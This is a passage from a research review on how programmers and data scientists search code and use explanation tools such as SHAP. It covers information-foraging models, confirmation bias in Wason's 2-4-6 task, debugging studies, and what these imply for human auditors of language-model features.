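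Even the good result was fairly coarse. On the broken feature, PFIS could produce a shortlist that included the right destination about 90% of the time, but it also included about a fifth of the wrong ones. In a program with 1,000 possible destinations, the list would have about 200 entries. The 2008 paper had reported that PFIS predicted a programmer's navigation better than another individual programmer's choices did, and almost as well as the other programmers' combined choices. This is impressive for a model that uses so little information, but both papers appear to use the same sessions, so they aren't independent tests.

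Later comparisons added a model that uses neither scent nor hypotheses, only how recently the programmer visited each method. Piorkowski and colleagues recorded one computer science student fixing bugs in two programs, and measured how often each model's ten best guesses included the next method he clicked on. Recency succeeded 54% of the time, and similarity to the bug report only 4%. A version of PFIS that also used recent visits did slightly better than recency alone. Its single best guess was right 20% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for any model based on one factor.

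When the researchers counted every method that came into view, including those the student reached by scrolling, closeness to the current method in the same file became the best predictor. It was right 87% of the time. Most of these moves were to the method just above or below, so a model can score very well just by predicting that people scroll.

A ranking based on one student is weak evidence. Singh (2015), in *An Empirical Evaluation Of Predictive Models Of Programmer Navigation*, repeated the work with ten participants and concluded that the earlier results did not generalise well, probably because of the small sample and the particular tasks. Recency did keep its advantage, and Singh, Henley and colleagues (2017), in *An empirical evaluation of models of programmer navigation*, found it significantly more accurate than the other models they tested. But recency explains very little, because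 the prediction is the same whether a programmer returns to a method to check a hypothesis, to follow a cue noticed earlier, or because closing a tab brought the previous file back onto the screen.

### Fixing, learning and getting lost

If scent depends on the searcher's goal, two people with the same bug report but different purposes should search differently. *To Fix or to Learn?* (2015), by Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, tested this with 11 computer science students. The researchers told six to fix a bug in a text editor and five to learn enough about it to help a new colleague fix it. Everyone had the same report, code and tools, and 30 minutes to work. The researchers then played back recordings of the sessions and asked the students why they went where they did, which yielded 81 decisions.

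The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of information they wanted, but they made their decisions in different places. Those learning about the bug more often chose their next step from displays that resembled a table of contents, such as the list of the program's components. Those fixing it more often used the stack trace, a list of the exact lines the program was running when it failed. One fixer said he wanted to do "as little of that really high level architectural stuff" as he could. Cues in the program's output, such as an error or a menu label, inspired about 45% of the learners' decisions but only 28% of the fixers'.

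Learners succeeded more often when they switched to an entirely different type of cue. They reached their goal in four of the nine cases where they switched, and in one of the 17 where they kept to a type they had just used. Fixers showed no reliable difference. The four successes came from just two learners, so the pattern may reflect those two learners' ability rather than a good tactic.

The original PFIS would make the same predictions for both groups whenever they started from the same place, because the bug report is its only statement of the goal. The theory can accommodate the difference if purpose changes the value people expect from a cue. But to predict the difference, a model would need to represent what the person is trying to do, which brings back part of what the 2013 paper was meant to leave out.

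Piorkowski and colleagues' 2016 study of developers showed that people also often overestimate what they will get from a visit, so a click is poor evidence that the person learned anything from it. The IBM programmers spoke of gaining scent 3.7 times as often as losing it. Disappointment may have been rarer in their sessions, or people may mention promising finds more readily than wasted visits, which would make searches sound more successful in a think-aloud study than they were.

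Searching can take up most of the time less experienced programmers spend debugging. In *How end-user programmers debug visual web-based programs* (2019), Kuttal, Sarma and colleagues gave 16 students from outside computer science faulty programs in Yahoo! Pipes, a service for combining web feeds by connecting boxes on a screen. Half used the ordinary service. The others had an extension that listed the faulty boxes, explained each error in plain language and offered hints. The eight without the extension spent an average of 73% of their time foraging (range 65% to 87%). Nine professionals whom Piorkowski and colleagues studied in 2013 spent 50%, but they had different tasks and tools, so experience may not account for the whole gap.

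Kuttal and colleagues looked closely at four of the students without the extension and found that the two unsuccessful ones foraged more than the two successful ones. In one task, an unsuccessful student visited ten patches and a successful one visited two. Faults that produced no error message were especially hard. Although students had a written description of what each program should do, those without the extension located only 11 of 24 such faults and fixed three. The group with the extension fixed 20 of 24. Knowing where to look probably explains much of the difference, though the hints must have helped too.

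### Where people go and what they conclude

The two accounts are mostly compatible because they answer different questions. PFIS estimates where a programmer will go next, while Brooks and Letovsky wanted to explain how a programmer comes to understand a program. Suppose two programmers read the bug report about garbled headlines and follow the same links to getTitle. One decides that the method fails to convert the HTML codes, and the other decides that the codes were already wrong when they arrived. PFIS would predict both routes equally well, but it can't show which programmer is right or explain why they differ. Lawrance and colleagues did not examine whether their participants' statements were correct.

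In the 2008 paper, Lawrance and colleagues wrote that programmers form hypotheses and then search for information to check them. They conjectured that these hypotheses share words with the bug report. If so, similarity to the bug report predicts navigation partly because it reflects what programmers are thinking. The 2013 paper makes the stronger claim that a model can leave hypotheses out. That is reasonable for a designer who wants to test a menu, but people may still rely on hypotheses even if the model works without them.

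Cues and hypotheses may also matter at different stages. Lawrance and colleagues analyzed recordings of two participants minute by minute and divided the work into six activities, from getting to know the program to checking a fix. The participants followed scent during all six, but 76 of their 101 statements about hypotheses came while they were working out a fix. Some clustering was inevitable, because fixing took up most of the time whenever they got that far, and the researchers had defined a hypothesis as an idea about the bug's location or its repair. It is still plausible that cues matter more for finding the right part of a program and hypotheses matter more for deciding what is wrong with it.

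The evidence suggests that programmers follow both hypotheses and cues. Chance discoveries often sent the IBM participants in a new direction, so they weren't relying only on a theory of the program to deduce where to look. But the maintainers in the field study confirmed or rejected more than half of their guesses, which suggests they were testing hypotheses as well as following words that caught their attention.

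### From program code to trained models

All of these studies observed people working on ordinary programs, so applying them to model inspection is an inference. The distinction between the route people take and the conclusion they reach should still apply, because it doesn't depend on what they are inspecting. A log of an auditor's clicks might show that a label attracted visits, but not what the auditor came to believe. An auditor's purpose should also still affect how they search. Someone trying to learn how a model does arithmetic may begin with an overview, while someone investigating one bad answer may go straight to the features active on that prompt.

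A researcher could adapt PFIS to attribution graphs by replacing the bug report with the auditor's question. Any test of this should include recency, because a list of recently opened features might predict the next click better than any measure of scent.

Feature labels would be less trustworthy cues than the names in code, however. Programmers choose names to tell other programmers what the code is for, even if they sometimes choose badly. A feature's label is only a later guess at a meaning that nobody chose. An adapted PFIS might therefore predict an auditor's route accurately but give little evidence of whether that route led towards the cause.

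Code also usually comes with some statement of what it should do. According to the bug report in one of the tasks that Piorkowski and colleagues set, a counter began at 1 and should begin at 0. From this, the student knew what was wrong, what the correct behavior was and which words to look for. A trained model often has no such specification. Two auditors may disagree about whether an answer is tactful or flattering, and they would then search the same graph for different things. The Dallas prompt is unusually easy because it has one correct answer.

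A reproducible failure is another advantage that auditors often lack. The IBM programmers sometimes worked hard to make RSSOwl fail so they could stop it at the right moment and see what it was doing. An auditor can get much the same benefit by rerunning a single prompt under fixed settings. But a complaint that a model treats one group worse than another may concern a small difference across thousands of answers, none of them clearly wrong on its own. The auditor must then choose which prompts to examine before choosing which features to open, and an unrepresentative prompt can mislead the whole search.

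Some complaints about models resemble the request for a missing software feature, where PFIS did worse than simple word matching. For example, an auditor may want to know why a model failed to mention a danger or ask a question. A graph of that answer shows only the features that were active, but the cause may be that something never became active. The screen may have no label that matches the auditor's question, and the auditor would need some idea of what should have been there to notice that it was missing.

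## Why do people keep a wrong hypothesis, and what makes them drop it?

Programmers often give up ideas, as the maintainers in the study by Vans and colleagues did, but they can also hold on to a single guess for a long time. A wrong idea can survive because the person runs only tests that it would pass anyway, explains away a result that contradicts it, or has no other idea to try.

### The 2-4-6 task

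Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and told them these fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the students wrote their own triples, with a reason for each, and he told them only whether each triple fitted. He asked them to announce a rule once they felt highly confident of it.

Suppose a student thinks the rule is "add two each time". She tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and gets a yes each time. Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Every triple that fits her rule also fits his, so she could keep testing such triples forever without getting a no. Trying 6, 4, 2 wouldn't help, because "add two" also predicts the no she would get. She can find her mistake only with a triple that breaks her rule and still gets a yes, such as 1, 4, 9.

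The first rule that students announced was right for six of them and wrong for 22, and one student never announced a rule. On average, the six had tried eight triples and the 22 had tried fewer than four. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no triples that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. For 18 of the 22, the rule they announced included the reason they had given for their first triple.

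When Wason told the 22 students that their rule was wrong, ten got it right on their next attempt, nine announced another wrong rule and three made no further announcement. In 16 of 31 cases, the next triple a student tried after he rejected a rule still fitted that rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One first proposed that the middle number was the mean of the other two. She then proposed that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gave the third, which describes the same triples. She gave up after 45 minutes. Wason suspected that such students thought their reworded rule was a new one.

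Wason designed the task so that the obvious guesses would be narrower than the real rule, which means its failure rate can't be used to estimate how often people go wrong elsewhere. He also considered whether the students were used to number puzzles with a single right answer, and whether the real rule seemed too trivial to propose. He thought these factors might explain a student's first wrong announcement, but not the second or third.

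### When it is sensible to test only positive cases

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call the students' habit a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts that the effect will occur. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the truth. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", the student's 1, 3, 5 would have been answered no at once. If it had been "consecutive even numbers", which is narrower than her guess, only positive tests could have exposed the error. Positive tests cannot reveal the error when the guess lies entirely inside a broader rule, as it does in the 2-4-6 task.

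Klayman and Ha also work out which kind of test is more likely to refute a hypothesis. Let $p(t)$ be the share of all cases that have the property of interest and $p(h)$ the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let $z^+$ be the chance that a case it picks out lacks the property, and $z^-$ the chance that a case it leaves out has the property. Then

$$z^+ = 1 - \frac{p(t)}{p(h)} + z^- \, \frac{1 - p(h)}{p(h)}$$

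A positive test refutes the hypothesis with probability $z^+$ and a negative test with probability $z^-$. If the guess is about the right size, $p(h)$ equals $p(t)$ and the equation reduces to

$$z^+ = z^- \, \frac{1 - p(t)}{p(t)}$$

So for anything that occurs in fewer than half of all cases, a positive test is more likely to expose a wrong hypothesis. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of texts and its label describes 1% of texts, but only half of the texts that fit the label activate the feature. Testing a random text that fits the label will expose the error half the time, while testing one that doesn't fit will expose it about once in 198 tries.

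Klayman and Ha point out that the habit of positive testing usually works well because most things people investigate, such as diseases, are rare. The harm each error does also matters. An employer may worry more about hiring someone incompetent than about rejecting someone good, and positive tests reveal bad hires. But a doctor screening for a dangerous infection needs to check people who tested negative.

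### A feature labelled "legal text"

An auditor can make the same mistake, as in this constructed example. She opens the page for a feature in a language model and sees that the texts that activate it most strongly are contracts, statutes and a court judgment, so she names the feature "legal text". To check, she runs a lease, a will and a tax regulation through the model, and the feature fires on all three. But it fires on all formal prose, including scientific papers and company reports, and legal documents top the list because they are the most formal.

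Suppose that legal documents make up 1% of the text collection and formal prose, which includes them, makes up 10%. She can't discover that the label is too narrow by testing legal documents. A random text from outside the law has about a 9% chance of activating the feature, so ten of them would reveal the problem about 61% of the time. A single scientific abstract would be enough. Chat messages are also outside her hypothesis, but the feature would be inactive on them whether it responds to legal text or to formal prose. Klayman and Ha distinguish more generally between looking for cases outside a hypothesis and looking for the cases most likely to refute it.

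Their positive test strategy also includes starting from cases where the effect is known to occur and checking whether the hypothesis fits them. The auditor does this when she reads the examples on the page. Nine in ten of the texts that activate this feature are not legal texts, so the same check would almost certainly have corrected her if the page had shown a random sample. She was misled because the page ranked the examples by how strongly they activate the feature.

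The error matters if she later finds the feature active while the model drafts a loan refusal. She may conclude that the model was drawing on the law, when the feature was active only because the letter was formal.

### Search, reading and fixation

Psychologists often call all of this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. The term covers several faults. Wason's students, for example, searched one-sidedly, but they had little room to misread his answers, which were only yes or no.

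Biased search can also mean choosing a test that would give the same result whether or not the belief is true. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments by Snyder and Swann in which people had to find out if someone was an extrovert. They often asked questions that introverts and extroverts answer in similar ways, such as what the person would do to liven up a party. In later studies, people generally chose more informative questions when they could, though they still preferred questions where a "yes" would support the hypothesis.

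Biased reading begins after a researcher has the evidence. Our auditor might find a scientific abstract among the examples and decide that it sounds like a patent. She would then have seen the text that could correct her, and running more tests might not help if she read all the results the same way.

Premature fixation means settling on one explanation before considering others. An auditor can choose her tests well and read them fairly, yet never think of "formal prose". A 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues, which Klayman and Ha also describe, shows how much a second idea can help. The researchers kept Wason's rule but called the triples that fitted it DAX and the rest MED. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they treated MED as a rule of its own and ran positive tests on it too.

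### Programmers with the wrong idea

Laboratory puzzles don't show whether people behave this way in skilled work. In *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, Vessey (1985) recorded 16 professional programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane as they thought aloud about a faulty COBOL program that produced a sales report. Vessey had removed the line that reset a marker after each change of branch or customer, so the report repeated numbers that it should have printed once.

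Nine of the programmers stated 19 hypotheses between them, but only one programmer suggested the marker. The most common suggestion, made nine times, was that the program did not clear the old line before printing the next. The programmers already had evidence against this, because the first part of the report was correct and would not have been if the program never cleared the line. Vessey observed that they tended to search for the instruction they thought was missing instead of working out what the report would look like without it.

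Vessey classed eight programmers as experts and eight as novices by how smoothly they worked. The experts took an average of 15 minutes 40 seconds and the novices 28 minutes 3 seconds. The experts' first guesses were no better than the novices', but the experts were less committed to theirs. Four novices held so firmly to an early hypothesis that they failed to understand the program or to check their repair, and no expert did this.

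However, the "expert" and "novice" labels came from the same recordings. They were based on how often people changed activity, went back to the symptoms or jumped around the program, which someone chasing a wrong idea would probably do more. Three of the four stuck novices also had the harder version of the bug. "Expert" also did not mean experienced, since the fastest programmer had been in the job for two weeks.

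For *A Tale from the Trenches* (2020), Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues watched ten developers at a US software startup do their normal work for up to an hour each. The team recorded 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or running a test, and judged that 953 showed at least one bias. Developers later undid, redid or discarded 759 of these (80%), compared with 345 of the other 1,131 (31%). The most common bias was fixation, which here meant sticking to a first assumption despite new information. It appeared in 477 actions, and the developers reversed 428 of them.

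These figures probably exaggerate how well anyone could spot a biased action at the time. The raters worked from records of entire sessions, so they presumably knew how each episode ended, and it is easier to call someone fixated after their idea has failed. One developer reversed 91 actions while convinced that a query's syntax was wrong, so a few long episodes contribute heavily to the total. Some reversals are also useful, such as when a developer makes a change to learn something and then removes it.

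*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) repeated the analysis with developers who used language models. Almost the same share of actions was biased (949 of 2,013, or 47%), but developers reversed only 27% of the biased ones, compared with 23% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models may have made poor choices less harmful, or the developers may have left more mistakes in place. Counting reversals can't distinguish between these explanations because it misses mistakes that nobody noticed. A study that counted how often auditors changed a label would have the same problem.

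### How often do people start with the right idea?

Alaboudi and LaToza (2020), in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, asked 20 participants from a graduate software engineering course, many of them working developers, to write down their hypotheses as they debugged three short web programs. Participants first spent up to seven minutes running a program without seeing its code. They then had ten minutes to read the code and documentation, and finally 20 minutes to edit and run it.

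In the 20 sessions without help, participants began with 27 hypotheses, of which three were correct. By the end they had recorded 38, of which 15 were correct. The median was two hypotheses per session, although the researchers had encouraged participants to write as many as they could. Many participants therefore had few alternatives if their first idea failed.

In other sessions, participants received help along with the code. Some saw two suspect places in the code, and others saw two possible explanations with advice on how to test each. Each pair had one right option and one wrong one, and the wrong one came first.

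| Help given | Sessions in which the participant fixed the bug |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 |
| Two suspect places | 13 of 20 |
| Two possible explanations | 16 of 20 |

Alaboudi and LaToza report that the explanations raised the success rate from 55% to 80%. They describe this as making success six times more likely, but the six is a ratio of odds, adjusted for experience, knowledge and task. Pointing out the suspect places made no significant difference. Some participants found it useful to know where to look but still didn't know what was wrong there.

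Participants received the list of explanations after writing their first guesses, so it may have led some of them to drop a wrong guess. It may also have helped people who were about to drop their guess anyway, and the success rates can't separate the two effects. The list was also unusually good because it always included the right answer. The result may not carry over to model inspection. If it does, a short list of possible reasons for the model's behaviour may help an auditor more than highlighting the most influential features in a graph.

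### What ended a wrong idea

None of these studies counted the reasons people dropped their hypotheses, but several describe individual cases. Sometimes people dropped a hypothesis because a prediction failed. One of the startup developers started a test and moved on to other work, expecting an email when it finished. When no email came after several minutes, she went back and found that the test data needed updating. Another saw no warnings in his editor and was sure he had finished reorganising some files, until the program failed when it ran.

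A failed prediction did not always make people drop a hypothesis. Some of Vessey's novices missed signs that their hypotheses were wrong, and Wason's students sometimes reworded a rule he had just rejected. In both cases, the person could keep the idea by changing something else. Two of Vessey's four stuck novices kept changing the program and left her to accept or reject each change, so frequent changes did not mean that they had changed their minds.

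People dropped other ideas when they had nothing left to try. Alaboudi and LaToza also studied recordings of three developers who live-streamed their programming. One thought he needed to specify a file type, read the documentation for a few minutes and stopped when he found no way to do it. A startup developer rewrote a command eight times before concluding that his data structure did not support what he wanted.

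Some people abandoned an attempt because it took too much effort, without having shown that the idea was wrong. One startup developer thought collecting some data by hand would be easier than learning how to query it. After 18 minutes, he found the work much harder than he had expected and decided to learn the query. Time spent is a poor test of a hypothesis because a correct explanation can also be slow to confirm.

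A suggestion from another person could quickly lead someone to drop a wrong hypothesis. One of the broadcasting developers had an error in a face detection program and spent about 20 minutes testing ideas from the internet. Two viewers then suggested that he had linked a software library incorrectly. He found the relevant instructions with a three-word search and fixed the problem. An auditor working alone has no viewers to suggest another hypothesis, and no one like Wason, who could tell his students that their rule was wrong.

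### When it is right to persist

In the 2-4-6 task, a single contrary answer disproves a hypothesis, because the feedback is always correct. Klayman and Ha show that when feedback contains errors, or when even the best rule has exceptions, a contrary result is only some evidence against the hypothesis. Their advice on choosing tests stays much the same, which is to prefer the kind whose chance of a contrary result is furthest above the error rate that even the best hypothesis would have.

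As an invented illustration, suppose an auditor is 80% sure that a feature's label is right. If it is right, the feature will still stay silent on 10% of the texts that fit the label. If it is wrong, the feature will stay silent on 40% of them. She tries one fitting text and the feature doesn't fire. Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = 0.5$$

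After one text fails, the auditor should be much less confident in the label, but it is still as likely to be right as wrong. If a second text also fails, the probability that the label is right falls to 20%. An auditor who dropped every label after one failure would throw away many correct ones, along with the work that went into them.

A test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. One startup developer tried five corrections to a query, and none worked. He then noticed that his editor had stopped colouring the code, because the programming environment behind it had crashed. He had to restart it and try all five again, since any of them might have been right. Similarly, if an auditor steered a feature through a faulty connection to the model, the output would stay the same, and she might wrongly conclude that the feature had no effect.

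A wrong hypothesis may be worth revising instead of discarding. The developer who looked for a way to specify a file type later found that he had passed a wrong value to the same software library, so his first guess had been close. Likewise, a student in the 2-4-6 task who gives up "add two" should keep the idea that the numbers increase.

Repeating a test guards against chance failures only if the repeats can fail for different reasons. The 20% in the illustration depends on the two texts being independent. If both begin with the same unusual heading, and that heading stops the feature from activating, the second failure adds almost no evidence.

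## How do data scientists of different experience use explanation tools?

The developers at the US startup could often run their code and see that a guess was wrong. Data scientists, who prepare data and train models on it, get less of this feedback, because a model trained on faulty data still produces predictions, which may look accurate. Explanation tools are supposed to help them notice such faults. Three studies, from 2020, 2024 and 2026, examined how data scientists use these tools. Harmanpreet Kaur worked on all three, and each used SHAP. The participants worked with tables of data, so applying the findings to auditors of language models is an inference.

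### Faults in a census dataset

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked six data scientists at a large technology company what tends to go wrong in their work, then built those problems into a task. They trained models on public data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave 11 data scientists a notebook containing the data, a model and an explanation tool.

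Five of the 11 used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough for people to inspect directly:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i} f_i(x_i)$$

The score is a constant plus one term $f_i$ for each input, and each term depends only on its own input. A plot of the term for age therefore shows part of the model itself. SHAP, by contrast, calculates a contribution for age afterwards, for a model too complex to plot, and that contribution can depend on the person's other inputs.

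People often fill gaps in a column with its average. One of the planted faults imitated a bad case of this for missing ages, with the researchers changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38. Suppose, in invented numbers, that a dataset has 1,000 people, 240 of them high earners, and that eight of the 25 people aged 38 are high earners. Changing the age of 24 other high earners to 38 raises the share of high earners at that age from 32% (8 of 25) to 65% (32 of 49). The model then learns that being 38 predicts a high income, which appears as a spike on a plot of age.

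| Problem | Form it took in the task | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate jobs | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Two columns for the same level of education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours in broad groups, such as 30 to 60 | 3 of 11 |
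| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | A request for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems. That average overstates how well they did, because the two problems they noticed most often were not faults in the data, and the question about the 1994 model nearly gave the answer away. The 11 participants had 44 chances to notice the other four problems and did so 11 times, even though the researchers asked directly about each affected column and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

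### How people explained the oddities away

Some participants saw the spike at age 38 and accepted it. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot accurately showed that the model favoured people aged 38, but the participant mistook this for a fact about income.

Another participant was more careful and ran a separate statistical test on the data. The result for age matched SHAP's, and the participant concluded "All's good!" with the highest possible confidence. But the test used the same altered ages as the model, so the results would have matched whether or not the ages were right. Checking the plot against the raw records, where an unusual number of people were exactly 38, could have exposed the fault. Others relied on the tools' reputation. One admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but reasoned that the tool was popular and must show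 them for a reason.

By contrast, two of the 11 participants made little use of the tool. One of the two realised they had probably been misreading SHAP's scores, wanted to go back over every answer, and began to doubt whether the tool explained anything.

To find out how common these reactions were, the researchers surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning. Each saw plots from one of the two tools and had a tutorial to consult. Only 5.6% accurately described the score on the axis of the plot for a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half described it incorrectly, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. The marking was strict. People who just repeated the axis title got credit only for a superficial answer, and someone can use a chart competently without being able to define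 its units. But a reader who mistakes a contribution for a prediction will misread the plot whenever a person with a good overall score has one large negative bar.

For 97 of the participants, the researchers had also rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared most important. These people found the model less reasonable than the others did, so they weren't trusting just any chart. But they were no more likely to voice suspicion and no less willing to deploy the model. One of them looked at the scrambled plots, listed a college education, a full-time job, a spouse and being white as signs of a high income, and wrote that this "makes actual sense". Someone with the genuine plots explained that widowed people earn more because they tend to inherit. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deployment.

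People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately, had less confidence in the model and were less willing to deploy it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among non-experts, who trusted biased models less when they understood the plots better. In the survey, though, experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the model (−0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in confidence. A participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years saw no "red flags" in the scrambled plots.

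### Quick answers from ready-made plots

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, proposed that results like these come from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an answer that seems good enough, because their information and powers of calculation are limited. A reader who quickly gets such an answer from a clear plot may stop looking.

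The researchers tested this on 119 machine learning practitioners, using the same census data with two of its faults, the altered ages and the duplicated education column. They randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group had an ordinary model and no explanation tool. Two had static plots, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. The other two had interactive dashboards, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let users change a person's details and see how the prediction changes. The researchers hoped that interactivity would slow people down and make them think.

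All participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. For one question, they saw the contributions for a single person, with the prediction cropped out, and had to choose what the model had predicted and why. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One wrong option was a low income because the model's constant was a large negative bar, which stood out visually. Another was a low income because the person had never married, which fit common sense.

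| Group | Average minutes | Correct answers | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM plots | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

People with a tool finished much faster than people without one, but got fewer answers right. Users of the interactive dashboards were as quick and as inaccurate as those with static plots, but they reported more effort and asked for more hints. One dashboard user called the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate".

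The tool groups' scores are even less impressive given that random guessing would score 40%, since the researchers counted two of the five options for each question as correct. Guessing would also produce plausible answers 60% of the time, because three of the five options counted as plausible. The four tool groups together chose plausible answers at that same rate. This complicates the evidence for satisficing, since Kaur and colleagues point to how often people with tools chose plausible answers over the fully reasoned one. Better evidence is that when these people chose a plausible but wrong answer, they most often picked the one that looked obvious on the plot, which someone who ignored the plot would have had no reason to prefer.

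The group without a tool could still get explanations. The hints included some of the same plots, and members of this group used three of the five hints on average. They also had links to software that could produce explanations, and they wrote code and read documentation far more often than the others. The experiment therefore compares plots that people had to seek out with plots already on the screen. It gives some reason to think that the work of finding or making a plot helps people understand it, though the extra time they spent with the data may have helped just as much.

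Experience made no difference to how much people settled for good-enough answers. Those who had spent more hours with explanation tools were slightly less likely to choose the answer that only looked right on the plot, but they could still fall back on common sense. One participant wrote that they had seen similar datasets before and could guess which inputs went together.

Confidence did not reliably predict accuracy either. In 2020, people who were more confident that they understood the plots read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), but in 2024, people who were more confident in their answers got fewer right (−0.25). The type of question might explain the difference. The 2020 survey asked people to read facts off a chart, such as which input ranked third, and people may be able to tell whether they can do that. The 2024 questions asked what the chart implied and offered tempting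 wrong answers. The 2024 correlation also combines all five groups, and the group without a tool was both the most accurate and the least confident, so it may not reflect how confidence relates to accuracy among people who use the same tool.

### Experts and novices on the Titanic

Unlike those two studies, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) set out to compare beginners with experienced people. The researchers classed 12 data scientists as experts and 11 as novices. Their first call, on public forums, attracted 400 people with high scores on a test of AI knowledge, but interviews suggested that most of them knew less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the sessions. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and personal contacts.

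Sessions averaged a little over an hour. Participants were first interviewed about their usual methods, then thought aloud as they explored a notebook with Titanic passenger records and a model that predicted who survived. The notebook also included a SHAP tutorial and several displays: bars ranking the inputs overall, bars for one passenger, scatter plots of how one input's contribution varied, a plot tracing how a single prediction built up, and a table of counterfactuals. Participants could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions, with the notebook still available.

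The experts began by considering the purpose of the data and making some guesses about it. One, for example, wondered whether a passenger's cabin was related to their class and whether it would be useful. Several criticised the notebook, asking for more data checks or a different model. When they reached SHAP, they used it to check ideas they already had. They typically read the tutorial, examined one representative plot and skimmed similar ones.

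The novices moved quickly through the data to the plots and used these to decide what to investigate. They asked what the colours meant, what range an axis covered and whether the values were absolute, and they remembered details that they later used in their answers. They also made up stories to explain the plots. One thought that first-class passengers had survived more often because they were in a more secure part of the ship with more boats. Another suspected that age had kept people from reaching the lifeboats, which led them to wonder whether having children mattered.

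Novices and experts both spent about 32% of their time on SHAP. Novices spent more on the tutorial (12.1% against 8.7%). Experts spent slightly more on reviewing the dataset (3.6% against 2.7%), a difference of roughly half a minute in an average session. The contrast between participants who put the data first and those who put the plots first is therefore based much more on what they said and the order in which they worked than on how long they spent on each.

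Experts were also more suspicious of SHAP, sometimes for good reasons. One could not work out whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. It was actually one input's contribution to one prediction, like the credit applicant's −0.20. He refused to base decisions on numbers he couldn't reconstruct, while most novices took them as given. But several experts also blamed SHAP for problems in the data or the model. Some plots showed signs that the model fit a few unusual passengers too closely, and these experts took the plots as further evidence that SHAP was unreliable. Only two experts recognised that SHAP was helping them see such a problem.

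After initial exploration, many experts felt they understood enough and stopped consulting particular plots. "Once I look at explanations I try to justify it against my intuition," one said. Novices kept going back to the plots. One said she did so before answering anything because some results had surprised her.

### Did the novices do better?

On the ten questions, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. Both groups were about equally confident, at 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7. In questions, the gap is about two-thirds of one question, and scores within each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 16.4 and 17.3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

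$$\sqrt{\frac{16.4^2}{11} + \frac{17.3^2}{12}} \approx 7.0$$

which is larger than the difference itself, 6.7 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 in the novices'. The study therefore gives little reason to think that novices in general would do better, though it does count against any large advantage for the experts on questions of this kind.

The questions also suited the novices' way of working. Many asked participants to interpret a particular plot, identify a type of plot or compare two passengers. Someone who had studied every plot would find these easier than someone who had looked at one and skimmed the rest. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the result more to different styles than to ability. Unlike the 2020 researchers, they did not plant faults in the data, so the novices' trust in the tool did little harm to their scores. The same trust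 might have lowered their scores if the data had contained altered ages, as the 2020 study's census data did.

The dataset was also a problem, because the Titanic records are a standard exercise for people learning data science, and many others know that women and first-class passengers were more likely to survive. Experts who skipped a plot because it seemed obvious were often right to do so, and novices who answered correctly may have already known the answer. Less familiar data would better show what each group learned from the plots.

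It is also unclear how different the groups were. All the participants were between 21 and 30, and the median job experience was about 16 months for experts and five for novices. The researchers had planned to classify people as experts if they scored at least 67% on the test of AI knowledge, but they changed the classification when an interview suggested otherwise. As a result, seven of the 11 novices had scored above the cut-off, one of them with 94%, and one expert had scored 45%. The interviews may well have been a better guide than the test. But the researchers used how people talked about their work to help sort them into groups, and then looked for differences in how the two groups talked about their work.

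*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) argues against dividing the users of these tools by expertise or job. It distinguishes formal knowledge, gained from study, from instrumental knowledge, gained from using tools, and personal knowledge, gained from experience. A student may know the mathematics behind SHAP but never have cleaned a messy dataset, while an analyst may have cleaned many without knowing the mathematics. Sorting them into experts and novices would hide which kind of knowledge helped each of them.

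### Trusting the plot or trusting the first idea

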